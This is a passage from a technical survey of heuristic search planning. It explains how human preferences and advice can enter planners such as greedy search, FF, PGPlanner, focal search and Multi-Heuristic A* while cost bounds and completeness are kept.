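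*Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning* (2025) notes that greedy search is complete on a finite graph. The search can still waste a lot of time, however. Valenzano and Xie describe a branching region in which every state looks slightly better than the one state that leads to the goal. Greedy search explores 1,024 states before it tries the right one if the region is 10 levels deep, and about a million if it is 20 levels deep. A planner with a time limit can therefore miss the solution because of a large finite region, just as it can because of an infinite one.

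### Random exploration

A simple remedy is to ignore the heuristic some of the time. With probability 1 − ε, *ε-greedy* search takes the state with the lowest h′, and otherwise it takes a random state from the open list. Valenzano and Xie prove that this makes the search *probabilistically complete*, meaning that the chance of missing a solution approaches zero as the search continues, however misleading the heuristic is.

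Their theorem requires a fixed upper limit on the number of successors per state and a plan whose states all get a fair chance. A state gets a fair chance if, whenever it is on the open list, its probability of being chosen next is at least φ divided by the length of the list, for some fixed φ above zero. In ε-greedy search, φ = ε for every state. Unlike the theorem for A*, this one allows zero-cost actions.

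The proof starts with a state n on the open list. Each exploration removes one state and adds at most k, so the list grows by at most k − 1 each time. The chance of picking n therefore shrinks no faster than 1/t, where t is the number of explorations. The sum 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + … grows without limit, so the probability of never picking n is zero. Once the search has explored n, the same argument applies to the next state on the plan, and so on to the goal.

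The theorem puts no limit on search time or plan cost. Valenzano and Xie calculate that, with ε = 0.5 and an infinite misleading region, the probability that the search has not yet explored the right state is 0.04 after 1,024 explorations and 0.001 after a million. This probability is roughly proportional to the inverse square root of the number of explorations, so halving it takes four times as many. The average waiting time in this example is infinite because the unlucky runs are so long.

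Valenzano and Xie show that making a random choice at every third step, rather than at random times, also works. A planner can also avoid randomness by taking the oldest state on the open list at every second step. Only finitely many states are ahead of any given state in that queue, so the planner eventually takes each one.

Planning with continuous quantities, such as how much fuel to load, violates the condition on successors because each state has infinitely many. *Handling Infinite Domain Parameters in Planning Through Best-First Search with Delayed Partial Expansions* (2025) extends probabilistic completeness to this setting by sampling the possible values, provided the sampling meets certain conditions.

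### Vetoes and discarded actions

Random exploration can only pick states that are on the open list. A *veto* keeps a state off the list, either because h′ is infinite there or because the planner discards the action that leads to it. Suppose the route through B is closed and the person vetoes A. The planner then reports that no plan exists, although the route through A is open. If A had a penalty of a million instead of a veto, A* would explore every state with a lower f-value and then return the plan through A.

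*The FF Planning System* (Hoffmann and Nebel, 2001) describes FF, a well-known planner that discards actions. FF computes its advice automatically by solving a simplified task in which actions never remove facts. An action is *helpful* if it adds a fact that the simplified task's solution needs after its first step. In one of the paper's examples, a robot holds two balls that belong in the next room. It could move there or drop either ball, but only moving is helpful, so FF considers one action instead of three.

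Hoffmann and Nebel also give a small task in which this filter removes every solution. Their version uses abstract facts, but a lamp and a radio that share one socket have the same structure. The radio is on, and the goal is to have both on. Plugging in the lamp turns the radio off, but the robot could instead fetch a battery and use it to turn on the lamp. In the simplified task nothing turns off, so plugging in the lamp looks like a one-step solution. The filter therefore keeps only two actions, plugging in the lamp and plugging in the radio, so FF can switch between them but never fetches the battery.

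FF's developers considered a filter that provably keeps the first action of every optimal plan, but in all their basic test domains it classed every action as helpful and so removed nothing. FF instead uses the incomplete filter in its first attempt, *enforced hill-climbing*, which searches outwards from the current state until it finds one with a lower h, commits to that state and repeats. If this attempt fails, FF starts again with greedy best-first search and no filter. In their tests, enforced hill-climbing failed on the same tasks with and without the filter, so the filter never caused a failure by itself.

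People could easily propose similar rules, such as never undoing finished work. *The Fast Downward Planning System* (Helmert, 2006) uses this rule, called goal protection, in an experimental search method. The rule makes some tasks unsolvable, because a planner must sometimes undo one goal to reach another. If the first attempt fails, the method tries again without the rule.

Fast Downward's main search instead keeps two open lists, one with all the states it has discovered and one with only those that a recommended action led to, and takes states from the two lists in turn. It usually explores recommended states much earlier but keeps the others available, so on a finite graph the search remains complete even if every recommendation is wrong.

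*Preferred Operators and Deferred Evaluation in Satisficing Planning* (Richter and Helmert, 2009) compared the two methods on 1,612 competition tasks, with a limit of 30 minutes per task. The advice again came from the planner's own heuristic. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved with standard greedy search and FF's heuristic.

| Tasks | No advice | Discard other actions | Second open list |
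| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average over all domains | 75 | 85 | 87 |
| Schedule | 22 | 88 | 100 |
| Satellite | 69 | 92 | 78 |
| Philosophers | 100 | 48 | 100 |

The version that discarded actions restarted without advice if it ran out of states, so when it failed in the Philosophers domain, it had probably run out of time. In large parts of that domain, the heuristic recommended 80–100% of the available actions, and only 5–10% of those led to a state with a better heuristic value. In Satellite, by contrast, discarding actions worked better because each state has very many successors.

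Richter and Helmert also measured how accurate advice must be to help. In an artificial search space, they varied the share of useful actions, those leading closer to the goal, that the advice recommended. It always recommended 10% of the other actions. Using the advice in a second open list beat using no advice once it recommended more than 20–30% of the useful actions, whereas discarding the actions it didn't recommend required 40–50%. The second list is therefore safer for advice from a person whose judgement is untested, in search time as well as completeness.

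### Asking an expert during the search

*Preference-Guided Planning* (Das, Doppa and colleagues, 2018) presents PGPlanner, a hierarchical planner that takes advice from a human expert. A hierarchical planner breaks a large task into smaller ones until each is a single action. For example, it might break building a house into laying a foundation, putting up walls and adding a roof. A *method* is one way of breaking up a task, and the expert says which methods to prefer or avoid in which situations.

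At each task, PGPlanner works as follows:

1. It tries out each available method for a fixed number of steps.
2. It gives the method a score of 1/D + 1/L + A. D is the number of goal facts still missing after the trial, L is the length of the trial plan, and A is the number of stored preferences for the method minus the number against it.
3. It turns the scores into probabilities in proportion to e^score and computes their entropy, a measure of how evenly they are spread.
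4. If the entropy is above 0.5, it asks the expert, stores the answer and computes the scores again.
5. It follows the method with the highest probability. If that fails, it goes back and tries the next one.

In one of the paper's examples, the task is to clear a block that has others on top of it. If the three methods have equal scores, each gets a probability of 0.33, and PGPlanner queries the expert. The expert prefers putting blocks on the table and advises against stacking them on block E. This advice changes the probabilities to 0.67 for the table, 0.09 for block E and 0.24 for the third method.

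In practice, these expert preferences decide the order wherever they apply, although Das and colleagues call them soft. One preference changes the score by 1, whereas the planner's own estimates differ by only 0.05 for two methods that leave the same number of goals unmet and have trial plans of 10 and 20 actions.

Since the advice only changes the order in which PGPlanner tries methods, the planner can still reach those the expert rejected. In a shorter conference version of the paper, Das and colleagues state that going back to the next-best method ensures completeness. This holds only if every failed attempt ends. A method that produces new tasks forever would trap the planner, much as the corridor traps greedy search.

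The tests of PGPlanner covered 190 problems from 12 domains, including the card game Freecell, the Towers of Hanoi and a set of real blocks with sensors, with a limit of 10 minutes per run. The other planners in the comparison were one that received no preferences, one that received them all in advance and one that asked for them at random moments. PGPlanner solved the largest share of problems in every domain, and its plans were the shortest on average for the problems that all four planners solved.

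The timing of the questions seems to explain part of the advantage. Preferences that PGPlanner asked for influenced the planner's decision in 87% of the cases where they applied, compared with 77% for preferences the expert gave in advance. PGPlanner also collected 80% of its preferences in the first 60% of the planning depth, where a good choice affects more of the plan.

The experts in these tests were the researchers, who knew the domains and had designed the planner. PGPlanner doesn't check its advice, and Das and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the expert is close to right. Even their own preferences, when given in advance, led to much longer plans on two problems in Depots, a domain about moving crates. The experiments don't measure how PGPlanner performs with a mistaken or careless adviser.

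### Strategies from people who are not experts

Kim, Banks and Shah (2017), in *Collaborative Planning with Encoding of Users' High-level Strategies*, tested advice from 36 people, mostly students. Each person worked on two problems, one about flying passengers between cities and one about pointing satellites at targets, and had 30 minutes to devise a strategy and a plan for each. Typical strategies were to use one plane as much as possible or to have all the passengers meet in one city. The researchers translated 53 of the 72 strategies into a formal planning language. The other 19, such as "pass by any bottlenecks", were too vague to translate.

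Unlike PGPlanner, this system put the preferences into the objective. A plan that broke a strategy incurred a penalty, which the researchers set at 20% of the problem's estimated cost. They chose penalties over strict requirements because requiring an infeasible strategy could make the problem unsolvable. When they deliberately added impossible strategies, the planners ignored them and still found plans, with penalties from 1% to 50%.

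The researchers then judged the finished plans by the original cost, without the penalties. Kim and colleagues report an average improvement of 12.6% over the planner alone. That figure matches the average for the four harder conditions, which involved quantities or timing. The improvement was statistically significant in each of those four. The average over all six conditions was about 8%. In the simplest satellite condition, the planner alone found an optimal plan with a cost of 43, and adding the strategies raised the average cost to 44.1.

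In some conditions, the planner's plans could be improved a lot. In one flight problem, its plan cost 18,210 without the strategies and 15,840 with them, while the participants' own plans cost 7,869 on average. But six of the 72 plans that people wrote were invalid, mostly because of arithmetic errors or unmet goals. Giving the strategies to the planner uses people's overview of the problem and leaves the planner to check each step.

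The two studies tested different kinds of adviser and different ways of using the advice, so they don't show whether a preference works better in the heuristic or in the objective. Both systems have a safeguard against bad advice. PGPlanner can return to a rejected method, and Kim and colleagues' planners can accept a penalty.

### When following the heuristic takes longer

Designers often give the heuristic more weight to speed up the search, but *When does Weighted A\* Fail?* (Wilt and Ruml, 2012) shows that this can have the opposite effect. In four of the problem types tested, greedy search explored more states than weighted A* with a moderate weight, and in two of those four it also explored more than plain A*.

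One of the two was a road network they designed, with 150 cities and 150 places in each. All roads out of a city start at its one central place, and the heuristic is the straight-line distance to the goal. A place at the edge of the wrong city can be very close to the goal in a straight line but many steps away by road, and greedy search explores such places first.

The best predictor of whether greedy search would work well was the correlation between the heuristic's value and the number of steps left to the goal. This correlation was at least 0.58 where greedy search worked well and at most 0.37 where it failed. Neither the size of the heuristic's errors nor its correlation with the true remaining cost predicted where greedy search would fail. In a sliding-tile puzzle where every move cost 1, the correlation with steps left was 0.71 and greedy search was fast. When moving tile number n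 cost 1/n instead, that correlation fell to 0.37 and greedy search did badly.

The rule has an exception for very accurate heuristics. In a version of the road network with more connections, h had almost no correlation with the number of steps but a correlation of 0.95 with the true cost, and greedy search was about as fast as the best weighted A*. A person's preference for quiet corridors or familiar rooms has no particular connection with either quantity. Adding it to h could weaken both correlations, so a fast planner may become slow.

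A planner may also reach a region where every state looks at least as bad as the one it came from. Platnick, Tomasz and colleagues (2025), in *Breadth-First Search vs. Restarting Random Walks for Escaping Uninformed Heuristic Regions*, calculate how long it takes to get out. *Breadth-first search* checks all states one step away, then all states two steps away, and so on. If the nearest exits are spread evenly among the N states at their depth, it checks on average

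(number of states at smaller depths) + (N + 1)/(number of exits + 1)

states. The alternative is to take random walks of a fixed length ℓ and start again after each failure. If a single walk succeeds with probability q, this takes at most ℓ/q + 1 checks on average.

Suppose that each state has four successors and the nearest exits are six steps away, at a depth with 4,096 states. With one exit, breadth-first search needs about 3,400 checks and random walks of six steps need about 24,600. With 100 exits, the random walks need only about 250 checks, but breadth-first search still needs about 1,400 because it must first check all 1,365 states at smaller depths. Random walks of five steps would never reach an exit. Predicting the effort therefore requires knowing the depth and number of exits, which are unknown before the search.

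Platnick and colleagues also show that, in tasks without undetected dead ends and where h takes only whole-number values, the effort of enforced hill-climbing grows at most in proportion to h(start) × kᴰ⁺¹. Here k is the largest number of successors and D is the greatest distance to an exit in any misleading region. If a preference makes one of these regions one step deeper, this limit can rise by a factor of k.

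In tests of enforced hill-climbing on planning benchmarks, neither breadth-first search nor random walks was always better. On 220 large tasks in domains where the distance to an exit can grow with task size, enforced hill-climbing solved 97 on average with breadth-first search and 108 with random walks of varying length. On 90 large tasks with dead ends that the heuristic fails to detect, breadth-first search solved 25 and random walks solved 22. Both methods are incomplete on these tasks because they commit to each improvement and cannot go back. Hoffmann and Nebel proved that checking in advance whether a task has dead ends is, in the worst case, as hard as deciding whether a planning task has a solution.

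## Letting preferences choose among near-optimal options: focal search

When a designer adds a preference to the heuristic of A*, the same number determines which state the planner expands next and when it may stop. A strong preference can therefore raise the plan's cost, and a cap that limits the cost also weakens the preference. *Focal search* uses separate numbers for the two decisions. It uses an admissible heuristic, unaffected by the person's preferences, to find the states with low enough estimated cost, then chooses among them by the person's ranking.

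Pearl and Kim introduced the method in 1982 as A*ε. They wanted speed, so their ranking estimated how much work was left. *Relaxed Models* (Stein and Lettmann, 2020) describes one of the original tests, which used tours of nine cities and ranked partial tours by the number of cities still to visit. On the harder tours, focal search and a related method explored 60% to 90% fewer states than A*, with a permitted excess cost of at most 20%.

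The ranking does not have to estimate anything. *ITA-ECBS* (2024), which uses focal search to assign targets to robots and plan their paths, notes that the ranking "could be any function defined by users". *Exploiting Learned Policies in Focal Search* (2021) derives it from a learned policy. Here the ranking will be a person's order of preference.

### The procedure

Focal search needs an admissible heuristic h, a factor w of at least 1 and a ranking. It then works as follows:

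1. Put the start state on the open list.
2. If the open list is empty, report failure. Otherwise find f_min, the smallest f = g + h on the list.
3. Let the *focal list* contain every open state with f ≤ w × f_min.
4. Take the state on the focal list that the ranking puts first. If it is a goal, return its plan.
5. Otherwise explore it as A* would, including any reopening, and go back to step 2.

With w = 1, focal search is A* with the person's ranking as the tie-breaking rule. As w grows, more states qualify, so the search applies the ranking to a larger set.

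In practice, the planner updates the focal list incrementally instead of rebuilding it at every step. Thayer, Ruml and Kreis (2009), in *Using Distance Estimates in Heuristic Search*, keep all open states in a tree sorted by f and the eligible ones in a second structure sorted by the ranking. When f_min changes, the planner only has to add to or remove from the second structure the states between the old limit and the new one.

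### Why the bound holds for any ranking

The proof has two steps. First, f_min never exceeds C*, because h is admissible. The argument for this lower bound in A* works for any order of exploration, as long as the planner reopens states.

Second, a goal state has h = 0, so its f is the full cost C of the plan that reaches it. The planner can return that plan only if the goal is on the focal list, which means

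C ≤ w × f_min ≤ w × C*

The proof doesn't use the ranking, so Stein and Lettmann state the theorem for any ranking. Even a ranking designed to make the plan's cost as high as possible could not push it above w × C*. On the small map with w = 1.4, that limit is 14. When the designer instead built a penalty of 100 on A into the heuristic, the limit was 109.

An overseer who wants the bound therefore has to check that h is admissible, that the planner reopens states, and that it applies the eligibility test correctly, but does not have to check or cap the person's preferences.

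Focal search is also complete under the same conditions on step costs and successors as A*, if h is never negative. The planner only explores states with f ≤ w × C*, so if every action costs at least c, no path it explores has more than w × C*/c steps, and the search must end. If a plan exists, the focal list cannot become empty before the planner finds one, because the state with f_min always qualifies for the list.

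In the endless corridor, a bonus that grew by 1 with each room made A* explore forever. Suppose instead that h is zero in every room and the person's ranking puts the corridor ahead of everything else. With w = 1.4, focal search explores 12 rooms of the corridor. A is still on the open list with f = 9, so the limit is 1.4 × 9 = 12.6. Room 13 has f = 13, which is over the limit, so the planner has to explore the rest of the map.

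A veto is also no longer dangerous if the designer expresses it by ranking the vetoed state last. The planner then avoids that state while it has any other eligible choice, but can still use it if every plan passes through it.

A bad ranking can still waste a great deal of effort. It can lead focal search through every state with f up to w × C*, whereas A* with an admissible heuristic never explores a state whose f is above C*. Reopening states adds more work, and its exponential worst case applies here too, as *Revisiting Bounded-Suboptimal Safe Interval Path Planning* (2020) notes for robots among moving obstacles.

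Stein and Lettmann also prove a result that raises one of the caps on preference penalties in ordinary A*. If a planner orders states by some value f′ that always lies between f and w × f, focal search would always allow the state with the smallest f′. A designer can therefore keep A* with reopening, add a penalty of up to (w − 1) × f(n) to each state, instead of the earlier (w − 1) × h(n), and still get a plan that costs at most w × C*. With w = 1.4, the cap at A on the small map rises from 2 to 3.6. Any penalty above 3 makes A* return the route through B, so a penalty within the new cap can now produce the preferred route.

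### Two traces on the small map

The person still prefers the route through B. The ranking puts the goal first, then B, then A. The table shows the search for two values of w. The limit is w × 9 while A is on the open list.

| Open list, with f | Choice with w = 1.25 | Choice with w = 1.4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| S: 9 | S | S |
| A: 9; B: 11 | B (limit 11.25) | B (limit 12.6) |
| A: 9; G, through B: 12 | A, because G is over the limit of 11.25 | G; the search returns S, B, G at a cost of 12 |
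| G, through A: 10 | G; the search returns S, A, G at a cost of 10 | |

With w = 1.25, the planner follows the preference for one step and then departs from it. C* is unknown during the search, so the planner compares the plan's cost with f_min, which is 9 until it explores A. To keep following the preference, it needs a w of at least 12/9, or about 1.33. This may surprise the person, because the route through B costs only 1.2 times as much as the cheapest plan, which is within the permitted factor of 1.25.

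Exploring A raises f_min to 10 and the limit to 12.5, which is high enough for the preferred plan. But by then the planner has found a cheaper path to G and replaced G's pointer to B. If each state included the robot's route, the two arrivals at G would be separate states, and the one through B would stay on the list. A factor of 1.2 would then be enough, provided the ranking put B and the arrival through B ahead of the arrival through A.

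A more accurate admissible heuristic also gives the person more influence under the same bound. If h(A) were 0, f_min would be 4 when the planner first reached G, and w would have to be 3 to allow the route through B. If h(A) were exactly 6, w would only have to be 1.2. *Accelerating Focal Search in Multi-Agent Path Finding with Tighter Lower Bounds* (2025) tightens the lower bound for teams of robots, with the aim of speeding up the search.

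An overseer who can name an acceptable cost in advance has a simpler option, *bounded-cost search*, which replaces w × f_min with a fixed budget. With a budget of 12, the planner explores S and B and returns the preferred plan. *New Results in Bounded-Suboptimal Search* (Fickert, Gu and Ruml, 2022) points out that a fixed limit also simplifies the algorithm's design, since eligibility no longer depends on a number that changes during the search. But the budget may be a poor guess. With a budget of 9, the planner finds no plan, and a budget of 50 would permit a plan that costs five times the optimum.

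### Eligible plans that the search never finds

Focal search guarantees a plan within the limit, but it may not return the one the person would like best of those plans, because the ranking compares only the states currently on the focal list and the search stops at the first goal it picks.

Suppose the small map has one more place, a viewpoint V. It costs 3 to get from A to V and 4 from V to the goal, so the route through A and V costs 11. The person likes V most and A least. With w = 1.4, the planner still explores S and B and returns the plan of cost 12. It never explores A, so it never reaches V, even though the route through V is cheaper and the person would have preferred it.

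A ranking that accounted for what lies beyond each state would avoid this, but it would require knowing a lot about the map in advance. Without such a ranking, the planner would have to keep searching after the first plan and compare all the plans within the limit, and there can be very many. If the preference is instead part of the objective, A* with an admissible heuristic finds the plan with the best combined score.

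A recent application shows how much the ranking can matter. In *Scalable Algorithms with Provable Optimality Bounds for the Multiple Watchman Route Problem*, Gouru, Felner and Li (2026) plan paths for a team of robots that must together see every cell of a map, for example when searching for survivors after a disaster. The goal is to make the team's longest path as short as possible. They tried two rankings, one using the sum of the robots' estimated remaining path lengths and the other using the longest of them.

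The table gives their results for three robots in a 32 × 32-cell maze. The third method is a version of weighted A* that they designed for this objective.

| Method | Cost with w = 2 | Cost with w = 5 | Time with w = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Optimal search | 92 | 92 | 7.4 s |
| Focal search, sum of remaining paths | 162 | 162 | 1.1 s |
| Focal search, longest remaining path | 127 | 127 | 1.1 s |
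| Weighted A* for teams | 124 | 129 | 1.3 s |

The optimal search has no weight, so its row repeats the optimum. With w = 2, the bound allows a cost of 184, and both focal searches stay below it. Their plan costs differ by 35, even though they use the same objective, admissible heuristic and w. Raising the bound from 184 to 460 changes neither result. In this maze, the ranking mattered far more than w, but only w appears in the guarantee.

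Gouru and colleagues then improved each plan by replanning the route of the robot with the longest path so that it covered only the cells that no other robot saw. With w = 2, this took less than 0.2 seconds and lowered the two focal-search costs to 125 and 107. If the ranking had expressed a person's preferences, this step could have undone their effect on the plan, because it selects the new route by length alone.

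With larger teams, focal search was slower than the weighted method. Gouru and colleagues think this is because more states qualify for the focal list. Their planner first makes a quick estimate for each state and computes a slower one later, but it needs the slower estimate for every state on the focal list.

### When the lower bound stops rising

The ranking can also nearly stall the search. Thayer and colleagues found that focal search worked well when w was large but otherwise often failed to find solutions, and they traced the failure to the way the two lists interact. With their rankings, the states that looked closest to the goal tended to have a high f, since f usually rises along a path. These states were already near the limit, and most of their successors exceeded it. The planner therefore worked through the focal list while few new states qualified for it. The limit rose and the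 list refilled only when the planner reached the state with f_min, which was often near the end of the list.

A person's preferences can easily cause the same problem. Suppose f_min is 100, w is 1.1 and each step along a quiet corridor adds 1 to f. The robot's planner can follow the corridor for ten steps before it reaches the limit of 110. It can't go further until f_min rises, which requires exploring every open state with f = 100. Those states lie on the noisy direct route, so the ranking puts them last, and the planner explores every other eligible state first.

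The wait can be unavoidable. Vu Duc, Le Huu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Probabilistic Focal Search* that focal search cannot return a plan while f_min is below C*/w, because any plan within the limit would have to cost less than C*, and no such plan exists.

The problem is smaller where costs rise slowly. In *RPT\**, Lyu, Cao and colleagues (2026) plan the order in which a robot visits places where a lost object might be. They minimize the expected length of the search, so each further stop is weighted by the chance that the robot hasn't found the object yet. They chose focal search after noticing that the expected cost grows slowly as the robot visits more places. Within a minute, their optimal planner handled up to 40 places, and the version with focal search handled up to 200 with plans within 10% of the optimum.

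Several methods deliberately raise f_min. The simplest that Fickert and colleagues tested alternates between three lists: a focal list in any order, a list sorted by a more realistic but inadmissible cost estimate, and a list sorted by f. The first two contain only eligible states, so the bound still holds. On benchmarks that included 1,652 planning tasks, this method did better overall than more elaborate ones designed to determine when raising f_min is worthwhile.

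Vu Duc and colleagues' planner chooses at random between following the ranking and exploring the state with f_min. That state is always eligible, so the proof of the bound holds for any probability of following the ranking. Their main tests set this probability to 0.7. They ran both versions with seven values of w between 1.05 and 2 on the 15-puzzle, on the pancake problem (sorting a stack by flipping its upper part) and on tours of 40 and 50 cities. They counted failed runs as 300 seconds, the time limit.

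| Problem | Solved by focal search | Solved with random choices of f_min | Average time, in seconds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15-puzzle | 44.3% | 83.6% | 169 → 51 |
| Pancakes | 70.2% | 72.0% | 90 → 85 |
| Tours of 40 cities | 78.6% | 99.4% | 83 → 3.6 |
| Tours of 50 cities | 58.3% | 96.4% | 135 → 15 |

On one 15-puzzle task in which heavier tiles cost more to move, the number of explored states fell from 444,774 to 43,972. The gains were largest when w was small. With w = 1.05, the random version solved 77 of the 100 tours with 50 cities, while plain focal search solved 25.

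The extra explorations were wasted when the focal list already held everything the search needed. In one pancake task, f_min was 98 throughout, so with w = 1.25 the limit was 122.5, and both versions found a plan with a cost of 117. The random version explored the same 147 states as plain focal search and 30 more. Across the pancake tasks that both versions solved, it explored 35% more states on average. On the 50-city tours with w = 2, both versions solved every task, but the random version explored 26% more states and took nearly twice as long. Vu Duc and colleagues also tried probabilities of 0.6 and 0.8 and found no value that was best everywhere.

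All these rankings estimated how close a state was to a solution, and the tests measured speed. When a ranking instead expresses a person's wishes, the random choices can also make the planner miss the route that person prefers. On the small map with w = 1.4, the planner returns the preferred route only if it follows the ranking twice in a row, first to B and then to the goal. If it explores A at either point, it finds the lower-cost route to G and returns that instead. If it follows the ranking with probability 0.7 at each choice, it returns the route through B in 49% of runs, whereas plain focal search returns it every time. The random choices also make the plan harder to predict, even for someone who knows the ranking, the heuristic and w.

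A planner can also find a plan first and prove the bound afterwards. *Revisiting Suboptimal Search* (Chen, Sturtevant and colleagues, 2019) treats these as separate tasks, so the search for a plan need not wait for f_min to rise. On the small map, a planner could keep the plan through B as a candidate and then explore A, which would raise f_min to 10. The candidate's cost of 12 would then be within the limit even with w = 1.25, and the planner could return that plan instead of the lower-cost one.

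## A person guiding a humanoid robot's planner

In the focal searches described so far, someone chose the ranking before the search began. A person who watches the search can see where it gets stuck and give advice about that one place. *Online, interactive user guidance for high-dimensional, constrained motion planning* (Islam, Salzman and Likhachev, 2017) describes a motion planner for a humanoid robot that prompts a person for such advice when the search stalls. The person puts the robot in a pose that should help the search past the difficulty. The planner turns the pose into an extra heuristic for Multi-Heuristic A*, an algorithm whose limit on plan cost holds however poor the extra heuristics are.

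### One anchor and any number of other heuristics

*Improved Multi-Heuristic A\* for Searching with Uncalibrated Heuristics* (Narayanan, Aine and Likhachev, 2015) describes a two-armed robot that has to drive into another room. A heuristic that measures only the distance to the goal leads the search to the doorway, where the robot's outstretched arms stop it from getting through. A heuristic that favours tucked-in arms would help at the door, and one that favours outstretched arms would help later, when the robot reaches for an object. Adding the two heuristics would favour half-tucked arms, which are no use in either place.

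Aine, Swaminathan and colleagues (2014), in *Multi-Heuristic A\**, therefore keep the heuristics apart. Their algorithm needs one consistent heuristic h₀, the *anchor*. The others, h₁, h₂ and so on, may overestimate by any amount. Each heuristic has its own open list, or queue, which ranks states by g + w₁ × hᵢ. All the queues share the same path costs g, so a cheaper path found through one queue is available to the rest. The planner goes through the non-anchor queues in turn and does the following for each:

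1. It compares the smallest value in the queue with the smallest value in the anchor queue. If the first is at most w₂ times the second, it uses this queue. Otherwise it uses the anchor queue.
2. If the best path to the goal found so far costs no more than the smallest value in the chosen queue, it returns that path.
3. Otherwise it removes the first state of the chosen queue from all queues, explores it, and adds or updates the resulting states.

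Once the planner explores a state from the anchor queue, it never returns that state to any queue. If it explores a state from another queue, it can return that state only to the anchor queue, and only if it finds a lower-cost path to it.

On the small map, the usual heuristic is the anchor, and h₁ encodes the preference for B, with h₁(S) = 7, h₁(A) = 10, h₁(B) = 2 and h₁(G) = 0. The weights are w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 1.4.

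| Smallest value in the anchor queue | Limit (1.4 times that value) | Smallest value in the preference queue | What the planner does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| S: 9 | 12.6 | S: 7 | explores S |
| A: 9 | 12.6 | B: 5 + 2 = 7 | explores B |
| A: 9 | 12.6 | G: 12 + 0 = 12 | returns S, B, G at a cost of 12 |

With w₂ = 1.25, the limit in the last row would be 11.25, so the planner would explore A from the anchor queue and return the route of cost 10.

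### Why the cost is at most w₁ × w₂ times the optimum

When the planner returns a plan of cost C, step 2 ensures that C is at most the smallest value in the chosen queue. Step 1 ensures that this value is at most w₂ times the smallest value in the anchor queue. We still need to show that the smallest value in the anchor queue never exceeds w₁ × C*.

Follow a cheapest plan from the start to the first state n that is still in the anchor queue. The planner has already explored every state before n. Each of those states passed on a path cost of at most w₁ times the lowest possible one. If the planner explored the state from the anchor queue, this follows from the property that lets weighted A* with a consistent heuristic keep its bound without reopening. If the planner explored it only from another queue, its path cost has not fallen since, because otherwise it would be back in the anchor queue.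 It therefore passed on its current g, which is within the factor because the state before it on the plan was. So g(n) is also at most w₁ times the lowest cost of reaching n. Since h₀(n) ≤ h*(n), the value of n in the anchor queue is at most w₁ × C*, and

C ≤ w₂ × (smallest anchor value) ≤ w₁ × w₂ × C*

As in focal search, the proof does not depend on the advice (h₁, h₂ and so on), so an overseer only has to check the anchor heuristic and the two weights.

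The planner explores each state at most twice, once from the anchor queue and once from all the other queues together. On a finite graph it therefore stops after at most twice as many explorations as there are states, with either a plan or a correct report that none exists. This rules out the exponential repeated work that reopening states can cause in A* and focal search. If the queues keep separate path costs, the limit rises to one exploration of each state per queue.

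Experiments are needed to show whether the extra heuristics save time. Aine and colleagues planned arm and base movements for the PR2, a wheeled robot with two arms, in kitchen-like rooms. With a cost bound of 50 and a limit of 60 seconds, Multi-Heuristic A* solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 31% for weighted A* with one heuristic. A greedy search with several heuristics and no cost bound solved 76%, but its plans had 57% higher costs. RRT-Connect, a popular method that samples random positions, solved 98% in about a fifth of the time but moved the robot's base 88% farther.

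### Advice on the wrong scale has no effect

The guarantee holds at any scale of h₁, but the scale affects how much h₁ influences the search. Suppose a designer multiplies every value of h₁ on the small map by 10. The order of preference stays the same, but the smallest value in the preference queue is 70 at the start and then 25, both above the limit of 12.6. The planner therefore uses the anchor queue both times, explores S and A, and returns the route through A.

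Narayanan and colleagues call this the calibration problem. A preference for tucked-in arms has no natural unit, so adding it to a distance makes little sense. Their improved versions rank states by the extra heuristic alone and use the anchor only to decide which states are eligible. One version, Focal-MHA*, is a focal search that cycles through several rankings and also explores the state with f_min once per round. It still explores each state at most twice. Another version, MHA*++, uses weighted A* as its anchor.

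They tested these on the PR2 in a kitchen with a doorway that the robot fits through only with its arm tucked in. The planner used 20 heuristics, most of them on scales unrelated to the cost. It had five minutes for each of 100 trials. The table shows the percentage of trials solved.

| Cost bound | Original Multi-Heuristic A* | Focal-MHA* | MHA*++ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 61 | 75 | 84 |
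| 10 | 0 | 74 | 83 |
| 5 | 0 | 74 | 66 |

In the original algorithm, an overseer who tightened the bound from 100 to 10 would have cut off the advice entirely, and the only sign would have been that the planner stopped finding plans. The original did much better when the extra heuristics had roughly the right scale, as in large sliding-tile puzzles. At a bound of 10, it solved 77 of 100 puzzles with 80 tiles, compared with 97 for MHA*++. Its results fell sharply when the researchers multiplied the heuristics by 5 or more.

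### Asking a person when the search is stuck

Islam and colleagues start with one general-purpose heuristic, called the baseline, and add a queue for a person's advice only when the search gets stuck. To detect this, the planner takes the last 200 states it explored from a queue and compares the lowest heuristic value among all 200 with the lowest among the first 150. If the most recent 50 states have not lowered the minimum by more than 50 units, the queue is in a *stagnation region*.

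The planner then shows the person the start, the goal and a pose from the region where the search is stuck. The person moves the robot's joints, hands and feet on the screen into a pose q that looks like a way out of that region. The program rejects poses in which the robot would collide with something, exceed a joint's range or fall over. The person doesn't need to know how the search works.

From q, the planner builds a new heuristic:

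- ĥ(s) = h_q(s) + h_goal(q), if the path to s has not passed through q
- ĥ(s) = h_goal(s), if it has

h_q(s) estimates the cost from s to the pose, and h_goal estimates the cost to the goal, so the first line is the estimated cost of reaching the goal through q. If someone pointed at B on the small map, the start would get a value of 5 + 6 = 11, assuming the estimated distance to B is exact. Once a path has gone through the pose, the second line removes the advice from the estimate so that it no longer keeps the search near the pose.

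The new heuristic gets its own queue. Since the queues share path costs and states, a promising state found by following the advice also appears in the other queues, and the baseline search can continue from there. What happens next depends on how the baseline search escaped:

- If the search passed through q, the planner discards the advice as used up.
- If it escaped without reaching q, the planner suspends the advice and tries it again the next time it is stuck, before asking the person for more.
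- If the advice queue itself stagnates, the planner discards the advice and asks for a new pose.

The pose is a suggestion, and the finished plan may not include it. The person also cannot guide the parts of the plan that the baseline heuristic handles without trouble. Someone who wants the robot to keep its arms low throughout can express this only where the search stalls.

Adding heuristics during a search does not undo the guarantees. In *Dynamic Multi-Heuristic A\**, Islam, Narayanan and Likhachev (2015) had already proved completeness and a cost bound for a version of Multi-Heuristic A\* that generates new heuristics as it runs, without help from a person.

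### Walking and ladder tests

The experiments used WAREC, a humanoid robot with four identical limbs of seven joints each. Its state has 34 dimensions, made up of 28 joint angles and six numbers for its position and orientation. It had to remain stable in every position, even when standing still.

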